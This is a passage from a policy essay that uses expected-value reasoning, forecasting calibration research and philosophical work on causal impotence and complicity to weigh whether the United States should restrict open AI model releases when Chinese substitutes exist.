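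Perfect forecasts are unavailable, but waiting can sometimes provide partial information. The earlier 80% forecast for models above China's proposed thresholds included a 70% chance that Beijing would license open releases almost automatically. If the final export catalogue confirmed this, the forecast would rise to 95% and America should not restrict open releases. If the catalogue ruled it out, the forecast would fall to 45% and a restriction would be worth 41.5. The second result has a 30% chance, so waiting for the catalogue is worth about 12, minus any harm an American release does in the meantime.

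*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) measures how useful such questions are by how much their answers reduce uncertainty on average. A useful question has to be specific and have a clear answer within the period. The unit is the bit. An even chance has one bit of uncertainty, and the 80% forecast has 0.72. Learning whether the catalogue keeps automatic licensing would remove about 0.22 bits, while learning whether one particular company's next top model stays closed would remove about 0.06.

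The number of bits of uncertainty an answer would remove helps in choosing what to ask, but not in deciding how much to pay for the answer. The catalogue removes just as much uncertainty in the base case, where its answer would not change the government's decision. *Information Systems in Management Science* credits Andrew Vazsonyi with a business example in which the value of information did not follow from the uncertainty it removed.

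Asking an AI system to find the right questions may not help much, though newer models may do better. Dai and colleagues had eight models propose questions about 293 events traded on a prediction market, then checked how far prices moved when the answers arrived. The strongest models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline that used random timing.

For a campaign group, a study of *d* is probably the best purchase. Suppose the group thinks the base case is 60% likely and the lost-position case 40%. The restriction is then worth 4.08 on average, so a $1 million campaign for it returns about $408,000 and is not worth running. If a study first showed which case was true, the group could campaign for the restriction in the base case, for a net gain of $640,000, or against it in the lost-position case, for a net gain of $440,000. The average net gain is $560,000,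 which is the most the group should pay for the study.

Such a study might ask companies that use American open models whether they would switch to a Chinese open model or to a closed American one. It could also measure how long defenders take to get a substitute they can legally use and then build working protection with it. Commey lists both as things nobody has measured.

To estimate *i*, a group could pay forecasters to estimate how likely China is to release if America restricts and how likely it is if America doesn't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends conditional questions because officials have neglected forecasts that do not show how their decisions affect outcomes. The difference between the two probabilities only approximates *i*, because forecasters may expect America to restrict mainly after a frightening accident, which would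 make China more cautious even without the restriction. The question should therefore specify why America restricts.

### Errors and their direction

Several common mistakes change the result by more than the whole value of the policy.

| Error | Correct value | Mistaken value |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding *p* from 0.9 to 1 (base case) | 16.4 | 6.9 |
| Counting only the chance that China holds back (lost-position case) | −14.4 | 10 |
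| Using a *p* of 0.9 for models with outstanding hacking ability, when 0.64 is right (lost-position case, *i* at zero) | 16.8 | −17 |
| Ignoring that the restriction makes China keener (base case) | 9.75 | 14.5 |
| Lowering *p* from 0.9 to 0.7 to justify a restriction (lost-position case) | −14.4 | 11.6 |

Rounding *p* up to 1 makes a restriction look worse than it is to someone who fears open models, but better than it is to the advocate of openness in the earlier example, who would put the harm at 6.9 instead of 16.4.

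Either side can make the mistake of counting only the case that favors it. A supporter of restriction who talks only about China holding back leaves out the loss of 27 if China releases. An opponent who talks only about customers moving to Chinese models leaves out the gain of 10 if China holds back.

Using one *p* for every model hides that a restriction may be worthwhile for only a few of them. With the lost-position values, the earlier forecasts and *i* at zero, a restriction is worth −26.1 for models below China's proposed thresholds, −4 for those above them and 16.8 for those with outstanding hacking ability. Averaging the three would give the wrong answer for at least one kind of model.

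A restriction is worth less if it provokes more Chinese releases, as in the table, or if America has to make concessions to get China's cooperation. Introducing a restriction the way Bush withdrew nuclear weapons in 1991 raised the earlier estimate of *i* from 0.015 to 0.0425. In the base case, that increase is worth about $2.6 billion. If China wanted looser chip controls in return, and these cost America more than that, the bargain would not be worth making.

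Adjusting *p* to suit a conclusion is the hardest mistake to catch, because nobody can prove that an estimate such as 0.7 is wrong. Writing down a forecast before calculating anything helps, as does using the same forecast for every policy, including subsidies for American open models.

### Overconfidence near 0 and 1

The futility argument needs a probability very close to 1, where people's forecasts are least reliable. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman collected more than 60,000 probability judgments from nearly 2,000 national security officials for *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). Statements they rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time. When they answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They were more overconfident about future events than about present facts. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) likewise found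 that participants' main error was choosing probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

If a 90% forecast about China needed the same correction as the officials' judgments, *p* would be 0.57, and the restriction in the lost-position case would be worth 28.5 instead of −14.4. That correction is probably too large, because the officials were answering surveys quickly, whereas a forecaster can draw on a long series of past Chinese releases. In the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, events that participants rated 95% likely happened closer to 85% of the time. Lowering *p* from 0.95 to 0.85 would still leave the restriction with a negative expected value in the lost-position case. Friedman's study also cites an analysis of 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts that found them underconfident.

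Some forecasters should use extreme probabilities. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) took 888,328 forecasts from the same tournament and rounded each to the midpoint of one of seven equal ranges, so anything from 86% to 100% became 93%. For most participants' extreme forecasts, this slightly improved accuracy on the typical question. For those of the "superforecasters", the top 2% of participants, it increased the error by about a third. A skilled forecaster can therefore tell 90% from 99%. An official report might call both "almost certain", but with *d* and *i* at zero, the $1 million campaign breaks even at 90% and loses nine-tenths of its money at 99%.

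AI forecasts are not necessarily better. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model gave itself an average 62% chance of solving each of 87 open mathematical problems and solved nine. It ranked the problems by difficulty fairly well, but its estimates were not usable as probabilities. Predicting one's own success is a different task from predicting Beijing's decisions, but anyone who uses a chatbot's estimate of *p* should first check its record on similar questions.

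Officials in Friedman's study made noticeably better judgments after spending two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence. He also found that people tend to believe whatever statement a question contains. When he gave one group a statement and another group its opposite, the average probabilities added up to 110%. A forecaster can guard against this by separately estimating the chance that China releases its models and the chance that it withholds them, then checking that the two add up to 100%.

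Regular feedback seems to help most. Scott Plous's textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* notes that expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and weather forecasters show little or no overconfidence. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that when American forecasters give a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time. People who forecast Chinese AI policy could get some of this feedback by predicting each new model's release date and license, then checking the results. But that would tell them little about how well they can predict a government ban on open releases, because there is no known case of one.

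## Acting on a small chance of making a difference

In the base case, a $1 million campaign is worth more than it costs, but it has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing the government's decision. Many people feel that such a small chance is no reason to act, whatever is at stake. Philosophers have debated this problem, which they call causal impotence, mostly for consumers, voters and polluters. One person's choice seems to change nothing, although millions of these choices together do a great deal of good or harm.

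### One purchase in twenty-five

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) defends acting on such chances. His main example is a shopper who believes that a factory-farmed chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating it. The butcher orders a crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25, so most purchases have no effect on the farm. But a shopper who doesn't know the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 more, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one more chicken ordered. The same is true for any crate size, because a 1 in *T* chance of causing an order for *T* chickens averages out at one.

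Kagan then corrects a detail by saying that a purchase's effect depends on the day's total, not the shopper's place in line. If 67 people buy chickens, the butcher orders two crates, as he would have done for 66, so even the 50th buyer made no difference. If exactly 50 people buy, any of them could have prevented the second order by not buying. The total has a 1 in 25 chance of being a multiple of 25, so the expected effect is still one chicken.

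The argument depends on the shopper not knowing whether their purchase will make a difference. Kagan imagines a phone call from the Friends of Chicken Consumption, who prove that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken that day. The shopper then knows that a 67th purchase will do no harm, and Kagan accepts that a consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, can't object to it. People who say that China will certainly release its models are in effect claiming the same kind of knowledge. If they were right, and the policy had no other effects, Kagan's reasoning would give nobody a reason to support a restriction.

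He does deny that many acts can together cause serious harm if none of them makes a difference. Suppose that a thousand people each control one switch on a torture machine, and that no switch changes what the victim feels. The victim would then give the same answer to "are you in pain?" after the last switch as before the first. That is absurd, so at least one switch must matter. The same reasoning applies when each developer of an open model says that theirs adds nothing to what attackers can already do. If attackers can do much more after twenty releases than before them, at least one release added something, though we can't tell which one from this argument.

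### Slack in the supply chain

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that the chance of making a difference is usually far lower than Kagan's 1 in *n*. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month, sells 14,000 to 16,000 to customers, and sells the rest to a neighbor as stove fuel. He will print 25,000 next month only if he sells more than 18,000 this month. One purchase would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering that increase to have an expected effect of one shirt. Given Richard's sales history, the chance is much lower. If sales followed a normal distribution with a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500, the chance would be about 1 in 80 billion, and the expected effect would be about one sixteen-millionth of a shirt.

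Budolfson thinks real markets have similar slack. Shops send unsold meat to dog-food plants, and ranchers decide how many cattle to raise based mainly on their land, money and the cost of feed. He argues that even a small buffer is enough, provided it is reliable. He also rejects the common assumption that as the chance of an effect falls, its size rises to match.

In *The Impotence of the Causal Impotence Objection*, Norcross replies that slack lowers the expected effect without removing it. Suppose 50,000 people have to give up chicken before farms cut production by the amount that 10,000 people eat. Each chicken forgone then saves a fifth of a chicken on average. Norcross is willing to assume as little as a twentieth. A factory chicken lives about six weeks, so a twentieth of its life is just over two days of suffering, which he thinks plainly outweighs the pleasure of a meal. Sellers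 also track purchases ever more closely, which should reduce the slack.

In *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Richard Yetter Chappell questions whether anyone can be so sure that a threshold is far away. That confidence requires other people's behavior to be stable, but someone thinking of giving up meat for moral reasons should suspect that others are thinking about it too. In *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* (2021), he calls the mistake of treating a tiny chance as no chance "rounding to zero".

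Norcross's figure of a twentieth is a guess, and the example of Richard's T-shirts shows that slack can reduce an effect by a factor of millions. Budolfson doesn't measure the slack in the chicken market either, but his argument still shows that you can infer little from an average about the effect of one more act unless you also know how close the total is to a threshold.

### Two or three countries are not a crowd

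Chinese open models provide slack. If America withholds a model, people who wanted it can use a Chinese one, much as an extra customer can take a shirt from Richard's surplus. This slack is more reliable because several companies can supply a substitute. Under the earlier assumptions about automatic licensing, the chance that all four capable companies withhold their models is only about 3%. But Chappell's doubt applies here too, because all four need permission from the same government, which is rewriting its rules.

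The comparison fails because a shopper is one of thousands, while a country that can produce the most capable models is one of two or three. With *d* and *i* at zero, such a country's policy matters whenever the others hold back. The earlier forecast gave a 20% chance of that for models above China's proposed thresholds, if China is the only other source. That chance is not negligible. Chinese officials also watch what Washington does, whereas farmers don't watch individual shoppers.

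The two cases also differ in how often the choice is repeated. A lifelong vegetarian turns down thousands of chickens, so the average effect per chicken is a fair guide to what that person will achieve. A country makes only a few decisions about its most dangerous models, so it may be right to act on a one in ten chance each time and still never see any benefit.

Kagan's calculation gives one chicken because the butcher has a reason to match his orders to his sales. The stakes of AI policy have no such link to the forecast. If *p* rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the chance of making a difference falls a hundredfold, but *D* does not grow a hundredfold to compensate, so an advocate can't answer a confident forecast merely by saying that the stakes are enormous. China's fear of a model would be some evidence of higher stakes, but not necessarily of stakes a hundred times as high.

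By contrast, many people sign letters, donate and call legislators. The debate about chickens is therefore more relevant to whether one person's advocacy is futile than to whether one country's policy is.

### The chance that one vote decides an election

Voting is the best-measured case of a small chance with large stakes. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2012) estimates the chance that one vote would decide the 2008 American presidential election. It multiplies the probability that the voter's state would be necessary for victory by the probability that the state's vote would be tied in that case. Based on forecasts from a week before the election, the chance was about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, and averaged about 1 in 60 million nationally.

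Those chances can still be worth a lot. If the better candidate would make each of 300 million Americans $1,000 better off, electing that candidate is worth $300 billion. An average vote for that candidate is worth $5,000 to the country, and a vote in one of the four states is worth $30,000. But a voter who is only 55% sure which candidate is better has a 45% chance of voting for the wrong one, which cuts the value of an average vote from $5,000 to $500.

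Chappell argues that this last doubt is separate from doubts about influence, because it would apply equally to someone certain to cast the deciding vote. He describes friends who argue that votes make no difference and, when he shows them otherwise, switch to saying that nobody knows which side deserves to win. People who first call restrictions on open models futile and then call them harmful are making the same kind of switch.

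Estimates of the chance that one vote is decisive depend heavily on how sure the forecaster is of the result. If each of a million voters independently has exactly a 51% chance of choosing the leading candidate, the chance of a tie is less than 1 in 10^89. But nobody knows that the figure is exactly 51%. *Casting the decisive vote* gives a minimum estimate based only on the number of voters and the underdog's chance of winning. If the underdog is less likely to win by a lot than by a little, getting exactly half the votes is at least as likely as the average winning total. With a million voters and a 10% chance for the underdog, that 10% is spread over 500,000 winning totals, so the chance of a tie is at least 1 in 5 million.

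Likewise, one more push from a campaign is much more likely to be decisive when well-informed people disagree about what the government will do than when they all expect the same result. But officials don't count letters the way election clerks count votes, and there is no formula for *c* like Gelman's. The voting estimates make it reasonable to take small chances seriously, but a campaign group can't use them to work out its own chance.

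### Whether futility also excuses people from politics

Some philosophers think individuals should support better climate policy but need not reduce their own greenhouse gas emissions, because doing so is futile. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, for example, wrote that it is better to enjoy a Sunday drive while working to make such drives illegal. Freiman (2023) argues in *Is It All For Nothing?* that this position is inconsistent, because if futility excuses the drive, it also excuses staying home on election day. One vote is very unlikely to decide a presidential election, and one fewer marcher usually would not change a protest's effect. Political action can also take more effort than it seems to, since voting usefully requires learning which policies work and setting aside one's own biases. Freiman takes no position on whether futility excuses either one.

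Budolfson, who holds the view Freiman attacks, compares climate change to a stampede. Anyone who stops running will be trampled, but each runner holds a button, and the stampede will end peacefully once more than half press theirs. Budolfson says runners need not stop but should press their buttons. Freiman replies that the example omits the chance that one press will matter, and that pressing a button takes a second while preparing to vote takes hours or days.

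Freiman's reply seems right for a crowd of voters, but two governments have something close to the button. America could offer to hold back a dangerous class of model, provided China does the same. America would lose little if China refused, but it might lose a great deal by holding back alone.

In AI policy, Freiman's criticism would apply to a developer who publishes a dangerous model because rivals will, while asking the government to restrain everyone. His parallel works for an ordinary employee or citizen, whose letter to Congress probably matters about as little as refusing to use the model. It is weaker for a large company. The company's own restraint may achieve nothing while a Chinese substitute is available, but its executives can call cabinet members, and in July 2026 such calls apparently had some effect. Still, a law that binds only American developers may also fail because the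 Chinese substitute would remain available. To be consistent, the company would have to lobby for something that changes China's behavior or helps defenders.

Freiman's point about protests also applies to the members of a campaign. Suppose that 10,000 people each give $100 to the $1 million campaign. If every dollar counts equally, each donor buys a 1 in 100 million chance of bringing about a restriction worth $16.4 billion, so each $100 donation has an expected value of $164. If the campaign would have reached its budget anyway and has no use for a surplus, the extra donor is like the shopper who buys the 67th chicken.

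Freiman, however, is asking what people are obliged to do, and much of his case rests on what they would have to give up. He says that a voter may go to the beach with the family instead of studying climate policy. An organization that has already raised money to influence AI policy doesn't face that kind of personal sacrifice. It has to choose between campaigns, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a difference is a good reason to choose one if the alternatives offer less.

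The strongest support for ignoring tiny chances comes from everyday risks, but the expected harms in these examples are small too. Budolfson observes that nobody condemns boiling water for tea because it might tip the climate into catastrophe, and Freiman adds that people may drive to an ice cream parlor even though their brakes might fail. There are about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so a four-mile trip has roughly a 1 in 20 million chance of involving a death. At $10 million per life, that is an expected loss of about 50 cents. An average vote in 2008 had an even smaller chance of mattering, but it was worth thousands of dollars in the example above.

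A small chance is a reason to act only if some evidence supports its size. Norcross recalls a physicist who tried to reassure a television audience by saying that the chance of a new particle collider destroying the Earth was no more than 1 in 10 million. At that upper limit, with seven billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 700. People who claimed to know the subject later told Norcross that the figure was wildly wrong and that there was no reason to think the chance was above zero. The physicist had probably chosen a number that sounded like "practically impossible". A campaigner's 1 in 10,000 could be the same kind of number, and multiplying it by $16.4 billion would then give a precise answer that no evidence supports.

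### "If we do not, someone else will"

In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, a paper about scientists offered work on chemical weapons and about British arms sales to South Africa, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) examined the excuse that someone else will do it anyway. He points out that it would also serve a hired killer or the supervisor of a gas chamber, since somebody can always be found for such jobs. Most people find the excuse absurd in those cases, but Glover thinks it is very hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences.

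One popular answer is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover, drawing on David Lyons, replies that this depends on how one describes the act. The result might be terrible if every country published dangerous models, but it would be no worse than before if every country published them only when a rival was certain to do so anyway. Once the description includes everything relevant, asking about everyone leads to the same answer as asking about oneself. Leaving out what others will do can lead to dangerous conclusions, such as that one state should disarm while its enemies stay armed.

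Glover prefers to look for side effects. A scientist who turns down the weapons job can do useful research instead, while the person who takes it might not have done anything useful otherwise. Refusing on principle may influence colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Effects can also build on one another in what Glover calls spirals. A small party that gains some votes looks more electable and gains more, and a currency that people are selling looks less safe and loses more buyers. Releases of dangerous models might spiral too, each making the next seem more normal. Glover admits it is usually hard to say where a spiral starts or how steep it will be, and that side effects don't always settle the matter, for example when an obscure scientist with a large family can find no other work.

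In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Ben Kuhn criticizes a modern version of the excuse. Some effective altruists had argued that taking a job in a harmful industry is acceptable because someone else would otherwise fill it. Kuhn replies that some firms hire everyone who is good enough, so a new employee takes nobody's place. In an ordinary market, an extra applicant pushes wages down a little, and firms hire more people. Hiring is also so opaque that outsiders can rarely tell what would have happened otherwise.

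In a comment on Kuhn's essay, Benjamin Todd of the careers organization 80,000 Hours estimates that adding one applicant creates 0.2 to 0.8 extra jobs, so replacement is partial. Another commenter, Paul, doubts that hidden details help Kuhn's case. Without those details, he would rely on ordinary supply and demand rather than assume that each new worker adds one to the total.

The idea of replacement fits open models even less well than it fits jobs. Only one person can fill a vacancy, but a Chinese company and an American one can both publish a model. Replacement happens among users instead, when people who cannot get the American model turn to the Chinese one. The counterpart of Todd's figure is the share of harmful use that would not move to the Chinese model. Nobody has measured this share, but it is probably highest for the casual wrongdoers in Commey's model.

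### Complicity, fairness and standing to negotiate

A government might refuse to allow a dangerous release simply because it doesn't want to take part in the harm. Derek Parfit's example of the Harmless Torturers, none of whom makes a perceptible difference to any victim, supports this idea. A New Statesman (2025) article quotes his conclusion that "we must appeal to what the torturers together do". On this view, an act is wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together do wrong. An American release could be wrong alongside a Chinese one, even if neither adds to the harm done by the other. In the same article, the philosopher Jeff McMahan wonders whether a torturer who causes one victim agony is no worse than one who imperceptibly raises the pain of a thousand.

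Kagan is not persuaded by appeals to groups. A group may have a duty to act differently, but it is unclear how that duty passes to a member who can't control the rest. He also doesn't accept dividing the outcome into shares. Suppose five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough. If each gets credit for five lives, the fifth rescuer should stay rather than leave to save one other person, even though leaving would save one more life overall. Similarly, holding America responsible for half the harm done by two equivalent releases doesn't show how much harm it could prevent.

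Budolfson raises a different problem for the common claim that buying from a wrongdoer is complicity because it benefits the wrongdoer. If one purchase has no effect on the firm's revenue, it provides no benefit, so the buyer isn't complicit in this way. This objection is weaker when a criminal uses a developer's own model, because the developer supplied the tool, even if another was available.

Fairness gives a government a reason to act that depends on what others do. Glover sees a real complaint against someone who stops helping to push a car uphill, because the rest have to push harder, but not against someone who skips an election their party will win anyway, because that adds no burden to other voters. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on his paper, objects that people who care about fairness think it matters even when no one bears an extra burden.

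Releasing models while a rival holds back is unfair because the country that releases wins users at the other's expense. Fairness therefore gives America a reason to restrain its developers if China is restraining its own, but it does little to justify a futile restriction if America expects China to release its models anyway. Freiman notes that Budolfson takes a similar view of emissions, arguing that a duty to cut them might arise once enough other people were doing so.

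A better reason to hold back in that situation is to preserve the government's standing to negotiate. Glover's point about hypocrisy applies to governments too. Washington would find it hard to ask Beijing to keep a dangerous class of model private while American companies were publishing models of that class. Restraint keeps the request credible even if it prevents no harm in the meantime. It may also influence third parties, because acts of moral independence, as Glover writes, "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". But a government that has already restrained its developers without conditions has one less concession to trade. The temporary restriction modeled on Bush's 1991 pledges would avoid much of this problem, because America would extend it only if China took steps in return.

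A strict consequentialist would accept standing to negotiate as a reason only if it might lead to a result such as an agreement or a lower *p*. It would then belong in *i*, and adding it as a separate matter of principle would count it twice. The same person would reject complicity and fairness as reasons wherever they changed no outcome. Glover has most sympathy with this position. He discusses a principle from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture, that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through me. He objects that one person keeps clean hands while others usually suffer for it. In a case he borrows from Bernard Williams, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives and offer to free nineteen if a visitor shoots one. Glover can admire a visitor who refuses, but he thinks the refusal is wrong because nineteen people die who could have been saved.

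If the United States restricted a model to avoid being complicit in its misuse, hospitals, researchers and small companies would lose a useful tool. A strict consequentialist would favor allowing the American release if China's had already given criminals everything the American one would. Someone who accepts Solzhenitsyn's principle could still oppose the release, but would have to say how large a loss to those users is justified.
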